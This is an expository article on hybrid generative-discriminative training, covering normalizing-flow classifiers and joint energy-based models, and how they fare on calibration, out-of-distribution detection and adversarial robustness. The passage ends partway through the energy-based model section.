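# Hybrid generative-discriminative training and energy-based classifiers under distribution shift

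## Classifiers, generative terms and distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, usually trained by adjusting their parameters until they give a high probability to the correct label of each training example. This training does not depend on how probable the example itself is. Hybrid generative-discriminative training adds a term to the loss that trains the network to model the inputs as well.

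Researchers have hoped that this extra term would help under *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives in use. An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the known classes whatever the input, so a network trained on cats and dogs will label a tractor as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence.

The idea dates from the late 1990s, and researchers are still testing it. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) examines four families of joint model on tables of numbers and categories. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a range of image networks that differ only in the weight on the extra term. The method is hard to judge because simpler techniques address most of the weaknesses it is meant to fix. For instance, one can rescale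 an ordinary classifier's confidence after training, or train it on inputs that an attacker has altered.

### Discriminative and generative models

Write x for the input and y for its label. A discriminative classifier models only p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A neural network does this by computing one number per class, the *logits* f(x)[1] to f(x)[K], which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

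$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{\sum_{y'} \exp f(x)[y']}$$

Training maximizes the sum of log p(y|x) over the labelled examples, which is the same thing as minimizing the cross-entropy loss.

A generative model describes the inputs, either alone, as p(x), or together with their labels, as p(x,y). It is called generative because sampling from it produces artificial examples. A joint model is also a classifier, because dividing p(x,y) by its sum over all labels gives p(y|x). The standard example is naive Bayes for text, which estimates how often each word appears in each class of document and multiplies the word probabilities as if words occurred independently. Logistic regression has a decision rule of the same form but fits its weights only to predict the label.

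Discriminative training usually generalizes better when labels are plentiful. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, attribute this to the mismatch between any generative model and the process that produced the data. However, a generative model can use unlabelled examples, which are often easy to collect. Bishop and Lasserre also cite a 2002 result by Ng and Jordan, who found that logistic regression beats naive Bayes only once the training set is large.

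### The hybrid objective

The product rule of probability connects the two kinds of model: log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x). The right-hand side is the ordinary classification objective plus a term for the inputs. The hybrid objective puts a weight on that second term:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = \sum_n \left[ \log p(y_n|x_n;\theta) + \lambda \log p(x_n;\theta) \right]$$

*Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses the objective log p(y|x) + λ log p(x), where λ log p(x) is the *generative term* and λ is the *generative weight*. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary classifier, setting it to 1 gives the full joint likelihood, and larger values make the network mostly a model of its inputs.

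Training this way requires a network that gives p(x) as well as p(y|x). A normalizing flow, which is an invertible network, gives an exact density. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) introduced the joint energy-based model (JEM), which computes an unnormalized density from the logits of an ordinary classifier.

Several papers use a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1 in place of λ, but its direction varies. Setting α = 0 gives the purely generative end for Bishop and Lasserre and the purely discriminative end for Chang Ortega and colleagues.

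A density can help a classifier in two ways. At test time, it can filter inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues propose computing p(x) for each new input and rejecting the input if p(x) falls below a threshold, set slightly under the lowest density of any training example. For a rejected input, the system outputs a fixed default, such as equal probabilities for all classes. This rule does not require hybrid training, since a separate density model could supply p(x) just as well without changing the classifier. During training, the generative term may also change p(y|x) itself, which could make the classifier better calibrated or harder to fool. This effect depends on how the density model and the classifier share parameters.

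### Why the generative term needs shared parameters

The argument goes back to a one-page note by Minka (2005), *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, developed it into a method, and Bishop and Lasserre give the full derivation. Suppose the classifier has parameters θ and the model of the inputs has its own parameters θ′:

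$$q(x,y|\theta,\theta') = p(y|x,\theta)\, p(x|\theta')$$

Suppose also that the prior treats the two sets as independent, p(θ,θ′) = p(θ)p(θ′). The quantity to maximize is then

$$\Big[\log p(\theta) + \sum_n \log p(y_n|x_n,\theta)\Big] + \Big[\log p(\theta') + \sum_n \log p(x_n|\theta')\Big]$$

The first bracket depends only on θ and the second only on θ′, so they can be maximized separately, and the solution for θ is exactly what ordinary discriminative training would find. Multiplying the second sum by any λ doesn't change the classifier. Adding any number of unlabelled images doesn't change it either, because they enter only the second bracket.

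If θ and θ′ are constrained to be equal, the result is the original generative model, and every input, labelled or not, influences the weights used for prediction. Bishop and Lasserre interpolate between this case and independent parameters with a prior whose logarithm contains the penalty −‖θ − θ′‖²/2σ². The two sets become equal as σ shrinks to zero and independent as σ grows without limit.

Minka concluded that "discriminative training" is a misnomer, because dropping the constraint θ = θ′ yields a different, more flexible model, which one then trains in the normal way. The extra flexibility can therefore help only when the generative model is wrong. Bishop and Lasserre point out that loosening the constraint would make the results worse if the data came from the model.

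They illustrate this with a toy problem. Two classes of points come from horizontally stretched Gaussian distributions, with 200 training points per class, only two of them labelled. The fitted model is deliberately wrong because it uses round Gaussians. The purely generative fit draws a decision boundary at right angles to the correct one, while the purely discriminative fit uses only the four labelled points and misses the stretch visible in the unlabelled ones. Test accuracy is highest somewhere between these two extremes. They found the same pattern in photographs of eight kinds of object, with 400 training images, 40 of them labelled.

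Both experiments use few labels and plentiful unlabelled data, the setting where the theory predicts a gain, and neither tests the classifier on shifted inputs. The case for the generative term is weaker when every training image has a label. The term then acts as a regularizer, a constraint that steers the shared weights towards features that also describe the inputs. Such features may be more reliable under shift, but the argument does not guarantee this.

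Bishop and Lasserre also object to the weighted sum itself. For intermediate weights it is not the likelihood of any well-defined model, so probability theory provides no basis for choosing λ. Their alternative doubles the number of parameters, which is a serious drawback for a large network. The deep hybrids of Nalisnick and colleagues and of Chang Ortega and colleagues use the weighted sum, and their classifier and generative model share most or all of the network.

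### Early hybrids

The early methods differ mainly in how much the generative and discriminative parts share. Jaakkola and Haussler (1999), in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, fitted a generative model first, then used the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to its parameters as features for a separate classifier, with no joint objective. This construction is known as the Fisher kernel. On 9,350 DNA fragments it beat two better generative models used alone, even when the features came from a model that assigned every sequence the same probability. Raina, Shen and colleagues (2004), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, estimated a text classifier's many word probabilities by counting, as naive Bayes does, and fitted only a handful of weights, such as one for the subject line and one for the message body, to predict the label.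 On every pair of newsgroups they tried, this hybrid had the lowest test error or came close to it. McCallum, Pal and colleagues (2006), in *Multi-Conditional Learning*, trained all the parameters on both goals at once. Their mean accuracy over twenty text data sets (ten collections, each with two vocabulary sizes) was 89.4%, against 87.7% for the discriminative counterpart and 86.5% for naive Bayes. The generative part in those experiments was log p(x|y), though they also proposed the log p(x) form. They warned that the results were quite sensitive to the weights on the two goals.

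### The scale problem

That sensitivity becomes severe with images. A 32 × 32 colour image, the format used in the ten-class CIFAR-10 benchmark, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. Researchers usually report a density model's likelihoods in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of dimensions, as in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). *StAD* (2026) adds a constant offset to this formula to correct for the scaling of pixel values. One can think of the total as the size of a compressed file, since a good density model could in principle encode the image in about that many bits.

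At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 × 3 = 9,216 bits to encode, and actual models come close to this. *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (2026) lists the RealNVP flow at 3.49 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 10,700 bits an image, and *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reaches 3.08, or about 9,460. The label is one of ten, so it carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, roughly one part in 2,800 of the 9,216. Improving the density model by a tenth of a percent saves about 9 bits, more than going from guessing the label to knowing it.

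*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model trained only on the joint likelihood can almost ignore the label without noticeably increasing its loss. The label still has some influence, because confident mistakes can add more than 3.3 bits to the loss, with no upper limit. But in the paper's experiments, a flow with a separate latent Gaussian for each class reached only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2% and made the density slightly worse, from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension. An ordinary Wide ResNet reaches 95.8% in the comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues, so the added loss closed much of the gap but far from all of it. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* reports both the best accuracy and the best likelihood among generative classifiers of its time, so the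 conflict between accuracy and likelihood may depend on the type of model as well as the objective.

This is why the hybrid objective needs λ. Nalisnick and colleagues introduced their λ because x has far more dimensions than y, and found that it improved performance. Setting λ to 1/3,072 would reduce a typical image's contribution to about 3 bits, the same order of magnitude as the label's.

Loss terms of equal size can still influence training unequally, however, because training follows gradients. Druck, Pal and colleagues (2007), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods*, cautioned that weights of 0.6 and 0.4 do not produce a 60/40 split of influence. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that the two terms' gradient norms can differ by orders of magnitude, enough to destabilize training. At each step, they multiply the generative term by the ratio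 of the two norms, so that both gradients are about the same size before α weights them. A value of λ from one paper therefore means little in another unless the model, data and scaling all match.

The mismatch in scale also limits how well a joint density can detect wrong labels. Following the reasoning of Fetaya and colleagues, a ten-class model can assign 99.999% probability to a label when log p(x|y) is only about 20 bits higher for that class than for each of the others. Likelihoods vary by far more than that between images, so an image paired with the wrong label does not have an unusually low joint density.

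### Kinds of distribution shift

The experiments on hybrid models involve several sorts of shift, and what counts as good behaviour depends on which one is present.

The inputs may change while the classes stay the same. For example, a classifier trained on clean photographs may be given blurred or noisy ones, which it should still label correctly. Chang Ortega and colleagues use a set of such image transformations, along with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. These pictures test whether a model relies on shape, as people mostly do, or on texture.

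The input may also belong to no known class, in which case every available label is wrong and the system should flag the input or abstain. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the task of distinguishing inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't. Grathwohl and colleagues, for example, train on CIFAR-10 and then test on images of house numbers or celebrity faces. The term is used loosely, and Chang Ortega and colleagues also apply "out-of-distribution" to transformed pictures of familiar classes. Rejecting unknown classes can conflict with classifying these transformed pictures. A blurred dog may well be improbable under a model of sharp photographs, so a density threshold strict enough to reject the house numbers might also reject a dog that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

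Adversarial perturbations are deliberate changes to an input, meant to cause an error and usually small enough that a person would still give the original label. The attacker searches for an altered input x′ within a distance ε of the original x, and results depend on ε and the distance measure. Ideally, the classifier labels x′ correctly, and if it can't, it should detect the perturbation. Some inputs don't fit neatly into any of these categories. For example, Fetaya and colleagues also test blends of two images from different classes, for which no single label is right.

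### How researchers measure the gains

Plain accuracy, the share of test inputs that get the right label, says nothing about whether a classifier's confidence is trustworthy. Confidence here means the probability it gives to its chosen label. A classifier is *calibrated* if it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and likewise at other levels. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages over the bins, weighting each by its number of predictions n_b:

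$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 with confidence 0.9, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 24 (60%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always predicts the same class with confidence 0.1 has an ECE of zero but is wrong 90% of the time.

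For OOD detection, the model gives each input a score, which is meant to be higher for familiar inputs. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. If two familiar inputs score 5 and 3 and two unfamiliar ones score 4 and 1, the familiar input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ranking is backwards. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes comparison easy, but it doesn't show how many familiar inputs a working system would have to reject.

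*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has perturbed them within the allowed distance. Any measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. For example, Fetaya and colleagues tested their reweighted model of handwritten digits with two attacks limited to the same distance. One fooled it 82% of the time, and the other fooled it every time.

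The last measure concerns the generative side. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares generated images with real ones. One passes both sets through a standard image network called Inception, summarizes each set of features by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where r stands for real and g for generated. Lower is better. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) evaluates it on 50,000 generated images.

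Grathwohl and colleagues rely on FID and a similar score because their model gives no normalized likelihood to report. Even when a likelihood is available, it is a poor guide to sample quality. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a mixture that produces white noise 99% of the time and samples from a good model the other 1%. The mixture's log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats (about 6.6 bits), below that of the good model, while the log-likelihoods of competing CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands. FID would easily detect the noise. But FID does not measure classification, so a good FID for a hybrid model shows that the generative term has taught the network something about images, but not whether the classifier benefited.

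## Classifiers built on normalizing flows

A normalizing flow computes log p(x) exactly for hybrid training, but all its layers must be invertible, which makes it a weaker classifier than an ordinary network of similar design. However, researchers can vary the generative weight λ while keeping the architecture fixed to see what the generative term does.

### From an invertible network to a density

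A flow f maps each input x to a vector z = f(x) of the same length. A simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian, assigns a density to z, and the change-of-variables formula converts it into a density for x:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The *Jacobian* ∂f/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f enlarges a small volume around x. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick et al., 2019) explains the formula as conservation of probability. A small region and its image under the flow must hold the same probability, so where f enlarges the region, the density at x exceeds the density at f(x). Suppose x is uniform between 0 and ½ and f(x) = 2x. Then z = f(x) is uniform between 0 and 1 with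 density 1, the Jacobian is 2, and p(x) = 1 × 2 = 2, which integrates to 1 over an interval of length ½.

Computing the determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 × 3,072 matrix at every training step would be very slow, so flows use layers with a cheap determinant. The usual choice is the *affine coupling layer*. It splits its input into halves x₁ and x₂, copies the first half, and scales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

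$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2 \odot \exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1)$$

Here ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and s and t can be any neural networks. Because h₁ equals x₁, one can recompute s and t from h₁ and solve for x₂ without inverting either network. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, s = log 2 and t = 1, the layer outputs 1 and 7, and the inverse recovers x₂ = (7 − 1)/2 = 3. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s, which is log 2 in this example, and the log-determinants of stacked layers add. RealNVP swaps the two halves between layers so that both are transformed. Its successor Glow instead mixes the channels with a learned matrix.

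### A linear classifier on the flow's output

Nalisnick and colleagues placed a linear classifier on top of a flow and called the result a deep invertible generalized linear model (DIGLM). Its joint density is

$$p(y,x) = p(y \mid f(x);\beta)\; p_z(f(x))\; \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where β holds the weights of the linear classifier. One forward pass through f produces z and the running total of the log-determinants, which is everything needed for both p(y|x) and p(x). The flow's parameters, which are nearly all of the model, appear in both factors. The generative term can therefore change the classifier, as the argument about shared parameters requires.

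Nalisnick and colleagues use λ to correct for scale, but they also interpret a small λ as a regularizer. The full likelihood increases with the determinant, so maximizing it pushes f to stretch the space around the training points, and small changes in the input then move z a long way. Older regularization methods penalize large derivatives instead. Lowering λ from 1 amounts to keeping the full likelihood and adding a penalty of (1 − λ) log|det ∂f/∂x|. This need not reduce the weight on the Gaussian term, because λ times the log-density of a unit Gaussian equals, up to a constant, the log-density of a Gaussian with variance 1/λ.

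This interpretation uses λ = 1 as its reference point. Compared with an ordinary classifier, where λ = 0, any positive λ adds a reward for stretching. The argument therefore explains why a small weight should be safer than a large one, but it gives no reason to expect a hybrid to be smoother than an ordinary classifier.

### What λ costs and gains

Nalisnick and colleagues trained the model on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They wrote λ as a multiple of 1/D, where D is the number of input dimensions, so λ = 1/D gives the average log-density per dimension a weight of 1. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) in the table is the average of −log p(y|x) for the correct label. The last column gives the average entropy of the predicted label probabilities on unfamiliar images, which are NotMNIST letters for the MNIST models and CIFAR-10 photographs for the SVHN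 models.

| Training data | λ | Test error | NLL | Bits per dimension | Entropy on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.67% | 0.082 | 81.80 | 0.130 |
| MNIST | 0.01/D | 0.73% | 0.035 | 1.83 | 2.300 |
| MNIST | 1/D | 2.22% | 0.081 | 1.26 | 2.300 |
| MNIST | 10/D | 4.01% | 0.145 | 1.25 | 2.300 |
| SVHN | 0 | 4.26% | 0.225 | 15.40 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.1/D | 4.86% | 0.260 | 3.35 | 1.153 |
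| SVHN | 1/D | 5.23% | 0.253 | 2.40 | 1.677 |
| SVHN | 10/D | 7.27% | 0.268 | 2.23 | 2.143 |

On MNIST, a very small weight on the density term raises the error only from 0.67% to 0.73%, or six more mistakes in 10,000 test images, and cuts the NLL by more than half. The tradeoff gets steadily worse at larger weights. Going from 1/D to 10/D improves the density by a hundredth of a bit per dimension but almost doubles the error. On SVHN, the plain classifier has both the lowest error and the lowest NLL, so the better label probabilities on MNIST did not carry over to photographs.

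### The rejection rule

The entropy column looks like the strongest evidence for the hybrid. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability, and for ten classes it ranges from 0 to log 10 ≈ 2.303. The plain MNIST classifier makes nearly certain predictions on letters, which it was not trained on (entropy 0.130), whereas every hybrid has an entropy of 2.300.

The rejection rule alone produces the entropy of 2.300. When an input's density falls below a threshold that depends on the least likely training example, the system outputs the label prior, which is the frequency of each class in the training set. MNIST's ten classes are about equally common, so the prior's entropy is close to log 10, and an entropy of 2.300 means the flow rejected practically every letter. This entropy does not show that p(y|x) became less confident, and Nalisnick and colleagues do not report the entropy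 before rejection. A separate flow with the same threshold, placed in front of the λ = 0 classifier, could have given the same result with no increase in error.

On SVHN the filter worked only partly. It rejected roughly an eighth of the CIFAR-10 images at 0.1/D, half at 1/D and nine tenths at 10/D, assuming that the images that passed kept the plain classifier's average entropy. The 10/D setting rejected the most, but it had 7.27% error. One reason the filter missed images may be that its threshold depends on a single training image, so one very odd house number in the training set loosens it for every later input.

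The rule also assumes that unfamiliar inputs get low densities, but flows sometimes assign unfamiliar images a higher density than their training data. Nalisnick and colleagues accept that the rule therefore has no guarantee.

### Flight delays

The same paper also tests the hybrid on data that shift naturally, predicting how late a flight will be from eight attributes. The training set is the first 5 million records and the test set the next 100,000, whose distribution differs slightly. The hybrid's root mean squared error (RMSE) was 40.46, a little worse than the 38.38 of the best earlier method, a Mondrian forest (a kind of random forest), but its NLL was much better, at 5.07 against 6.91. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the better NLL to the flow's ability to detect the shift, and the test flights do have lower densities on average than the training flights.

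However, they did not train the same network with λ = 0, so their results don't isolate the effect of the generative term. The network also predicted a separate variance for each flight, which can lower the NLL even without a density model.

A rough calculation suggests that the generative term explains little of the gap. A Gaussian forecast with the same standard deviation for every flight, equal to the hybrid's RMSE, would have an NLL of log 40.46 + ½ log(2πe) ≈ 5.12, nearly as good as the hybrid's 5.07. The same formula applied to the forest's RMSE gives 5.07. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the test errors to set the standard deviation. Still, they indicate that the forest's 6.91 came mostly from poor uncertainty estimates, which a single well-chosen standard deviation would have corrected.

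### Unlabelled examples

The theory predicts the clearest gains where labels are scarce. With 1,000 labelled MNIST digits, the hybrid's error was 6.61%, and adding the remaining digits without labels cut it to 0.99%. On SVHN, the same step cut the error from 19.26% to 5.90%. But Nalisnick and colleagues also used the unlabelled images in two loss terms that don't need a density. One favours confident predictions, and the other, called virtual adversarial training, penalizes changes in predictions under small perturbations. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain came from the generative term, log p(x).

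Ohtsubo, Matsukawa and Suzuki (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification with Deep Invertible Hybrid Models*, give a cleaner test. Their model sorts images into five classes absent from training, given five examples of each. It averages the flow's outputs for the five examples of a class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The objective is otherwise the same as the DIGLM's. On mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 classes of photographs, intermediate values of the generative weight λ gave higher accuracy than λ = 0 or λ = 1. On a set of faces with no unlabelled images, they selected λ = 0 by validation, which switches the generative term off. Both results fit the view that the term helps by letting the model use unlabelled data.

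### The accuracy cost of invertibility

On CIFAR-10, which is harder than digits or house numbers, flow-based classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. In a comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues, Glow reaches 67.6% accuracy and a Residual Flow, whose residual blocks are constrained to be invertible, reaches 70.3%, while a Wide ResNet reaches 95.8%.

These figures combine the added error from the invertible architecture with the added error from the density objective. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Mackowiak et al., 2020) separates the two by comparing matched networks trained with the same hyperparameters. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet had 6.51% error and an invertible network trained only to predict labels had 9.22%, so invertibility alone added 2.7 points. Most of the 25-point gap in the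 comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues therefore probably comes from giving the density too much weight. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2019) also notes that training residual flows on classification and density estimation together made both worse.

Invertible networks classify less well than ordinary ones partly because they have to carry every input dimension to the end. An ordinary network can discard detail, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, modelled a flow as closely as possible on ResNet-50, a standard network for 224 × 224 images. The flow's first stage has 12 channels, the most that the input's dimensions allow at that resolution, while ResNet-50 has 64. The flow's final output has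 150,528 numbers, the same as the input, while ResNet-50's has 2,048.

A flow also cannot change the topology of the data. Izmailov and colleagues show this with two classes of points on concentric circles. No continuous invertible map turns a ring into a filled disc, so their flow could not fit the data perfectly.

### One Gaussian per class

The DIGLM uses a single Gaussian for all of z and adds a classifier on top. Izmailov and colleagues removed the separate classifier. Their FlowGMM gives each class its own Gaussian in the latent space, with centre μ_y, and classifies by Bayes' rule. With equally common classes and unit variances,

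$$p(y|x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(f(x);\mu_y, I)}{\sum_{k} \mathcal{N}(f(x);\mu_k, I)}$$

The Jacobian appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the predicted class is the one whose centre is nearest to f(x). Expanding the squared distances shows that p(y|x) is still a softmax of linear functions of f(x), as in the DIGLM. Here, though, the centres also define the density, so no parameter is used only for classification.

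Training such a model on log p(x|y) alone can fail badly. Fetaya and colleagues got only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to Ardizzone and colleagues, the likelihood pulls each image towards the centre of its own class, but nothing pushes it away from the other centres. The centres drift together until the model describes images in general and hardly distinguishes the classes. Their own version had an error of 61.75%, which fell to 40.04% when they fixed the centres on a sphere to keep them from merging.

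The distance between the centres probably matters a great deal. Izmailov and colleagues drew theirs at random from a standard Gaussian and kept them fixed. In 3,072 dimensions, two such centres lie about √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 78 units apart, so an image that lands on the wrong centre loses half the squared distance, or about 3,070 nats, of log-likelihood. The label's contribution to the likelihood is then no longer negligible compared with the image's. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) lists FlowGMM at 88.44% on CIFAR-10. However, distances this large make predictions almost certain, whether right or wrong, so Izmailov and colleagues calibrated the probabilities by rescaling the Gaussians' variances after training.

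Ardizzone and colleagues chose to change the loss. They started from the *information bottleneck*, a principle that a representation should keep information about the label and discard other information about the input. An invertible network discards nothing, so the principle has no meaning for it as it stands. They therefore added very faint noise to the input. As the noise shrinks, the penalty on information about x becomes −log p(x), and the loss is

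$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(x) - \beta \log p(y|x)$$

Dividing by β gives the hybrid objective with λ = 1/β. The log p(y|x) term supplies the missing repulsion, since raising the probability of the right class lowers that of the others. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in terms of λ. The AUROC column gives the average over four kinds of unfamiliar image, for a test that rejects images whose density is too low or too high.

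| Model | Error | Bits per dimension | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 6.51% | – | 0.76% | – |
| Invertible network, softmax classifier | 9.22% | – | 0.79% | – |
| Gaussian per class, λ = 0 | 8.72% | 17.27 | 0.81% | 0.61 |
| Gaussian per class, λ = 1/D | 10.27% | 5.25 | 0.54% | 0.69 |
| Gaussian per class, λ = 1 | 61.75% | 4.81 | 4.17% | 0.74 |
| Density only | – | 4.80 | – | 0.75 |

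At λ = 1/D the model has the lowest calibration error of the group, but its accuracy is 1.6 points lower than at λ = 0. The baselines do not include a ResNet with its confidence rescaled after training, an alternative that takes little extra compute. The model gets worse at detecting unfamiliar images as it gets better at classifying. On small ImageNet photographs of other objects, its AUROC is between 0.54 and 0.56 at every setting, little better than guessing.

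The loss in accuracy also grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Carmichael and colleagues list the same method's accuracy as 66.22% for λ = 0 and 57.43% for λ = 1/D.

### Larger images and newer flows

Mackowiak and colleagues trained this model on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and full-sized photographs. They reported that accuracy rose from 67.30% at the most generative setting that still classifies to 76.27% with no generative term, against 77.40% for ResNet-50. Bits per dimension rose from 4.34 to 47.01 over the same range, while a flow trained on density alone reached 2.59. No setting comes close to the best value on both measures. The flow uses 9.08 billion operations per image, against 4.07 billion for ResNet-50, and has 77.5 million parameters, against 25.6 million, partly because every class has a centre in 150,528 dimensions.

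In exchange, the more generative models were overconfident less often. Among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, ResNet-50 was wrong 6.75 times as often as it should have been, while the most generative flow was wrong 3.87 times as often as it should have been. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, every version of the flow made more errors than ResNet-50.

The ImageNet accuracies are in doubt because Carmichael and colleagues could reproduce only the result for the plain classifier, the model with no generative term. They obtained 74.40% for it, close to the published figure. For the six models with a generative term, they obtained 25.30%, 0.56%, 0.21%, 0.12%, 0.76% and 36.81%. Guessing would give 0.1%. Training one of the failed models for ten more epochs with the original script did not raise its accuracy above 1%. Accuracies near chance seem more likely to come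 from faulty released weights or code than from a mediocre method, so the published numbers may still be right.

ProtoFlow reaches 91.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 3.95 bits per dimension, and 69.80% on CIFAR-100. It models each class with ten Gaussians and starts from a strong flow pretrained to model the density of ImageNet images. It trains mainly on the classification loss, and at test time it averages over 100 random samples and five altered copies of each image. Even with this pretraining and averaging, its CIFAR-10 accuracy is below the 93.49% of the ordinary ResNet in the experiments of Ardizzone and colleagues.

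ProtoFlow's calibration also looks better in the published comparison than it is. Carmichael and colleagues list an ECE of 0.083 for ProtoFlow and 0.54 for the model of Ardizzone and colleagues, but the 0.54 is a percentage and the 0.083 appears to be a fraction. If so, ProtoFlow's ECE is about 8.3%, almost equal to its error rate of 8.46%, as would happen if the model were nearly certain of every answer.

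### Why a good density does not guarantee safety

These weaknesses may remain even as flows get better at modelling images. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which an almost perfect model still fails. Class 0 lies mostly in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ around the origin, and class 1 lies mostly in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3. A small share of class 0 and a far smaller share of class 1 lie inside the unit ball, so a point there almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

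In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. With Δ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, the unit ball fills about one part in 10¹²⁷ of the larger one. The model thus gives class 0 almost no probability inside the unit ball and labels every point there as class 1. So few data points fall there that the model's overall fit can be arbitrarily close to perfect. Yet an attacker can change the model's label for almost any point of class 0, which makes up half of the data, by moving it inwards by at most Δ. The density rises as the point moves, so a threshold like the one in the rejection rule would not catch the change.

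This proves only that a good density cannot guarantee safety, since real images may not have such a geometry. Experiments by Fetaya and colleagues suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. They blended pairs of images from different classes and measured the density of the blends. Blends of two handwritten digits were far less likely than real digits, but blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs were more likely than the photographs themselves, and the model labelled them with high confidence. An attack that searches along such paths while trying to stay above the density threshold failed on every digit and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

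## Joint energy-based models: reading a density from a classifier's logits

Unlike a flow, the joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues works with almost any classifier architecture. However, it gives the density only up to an unknown constant factor, and training it requires samples from the model, which are slow to produce and only approximate.

### Energies and the partition function

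An energy-based model (EBM) assigns each input x a single number, the energy E(x), and defines the density as

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(-E(x))\, dx$$

Low energy means high probability, and dividing by the partition function Z makes the density integrate to 1. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, point out that E can be any function for which Z is finite. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so for images any continuous network meets this condition.

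Nobody can compute Z exactly for images. Even with only 256 levels per pixel value, the sum would need the energy of all 256^3,072 ≈ 10^7,398 possible 32 × 32 colour images. But the ratio of two densities under the same model does not involve Z, because p(x₁)/p(x₂) = exp(E(x₂) − E(x₁)), so one can rank inputs by density without knowing any of the densities. This does not work for comparing the likelihoods of different models, since each has its own Z.

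### Three distributions from one set of logits

Grathwohl and colleagues take the logits f(x)[y] of an ordinary classifier and treat each one as a negative energy for an input paired with a label, E(x,y) = −f(x)[y]. The joint distribution is then

$$p(x,y) = \frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \int \exp f(x')[y']\, dx'$$

Summing over the labels gives the density of the input alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y \exp f(x)[y]}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = \text{LSE}(x) - \log Z$$

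where LSE(x) = log Σ exp f(x)[y] is the *log-sum-exp* of the logits. The energy of x is therefore −LSE(x). Dividing the joint distribution by this density gives the class probabilities:

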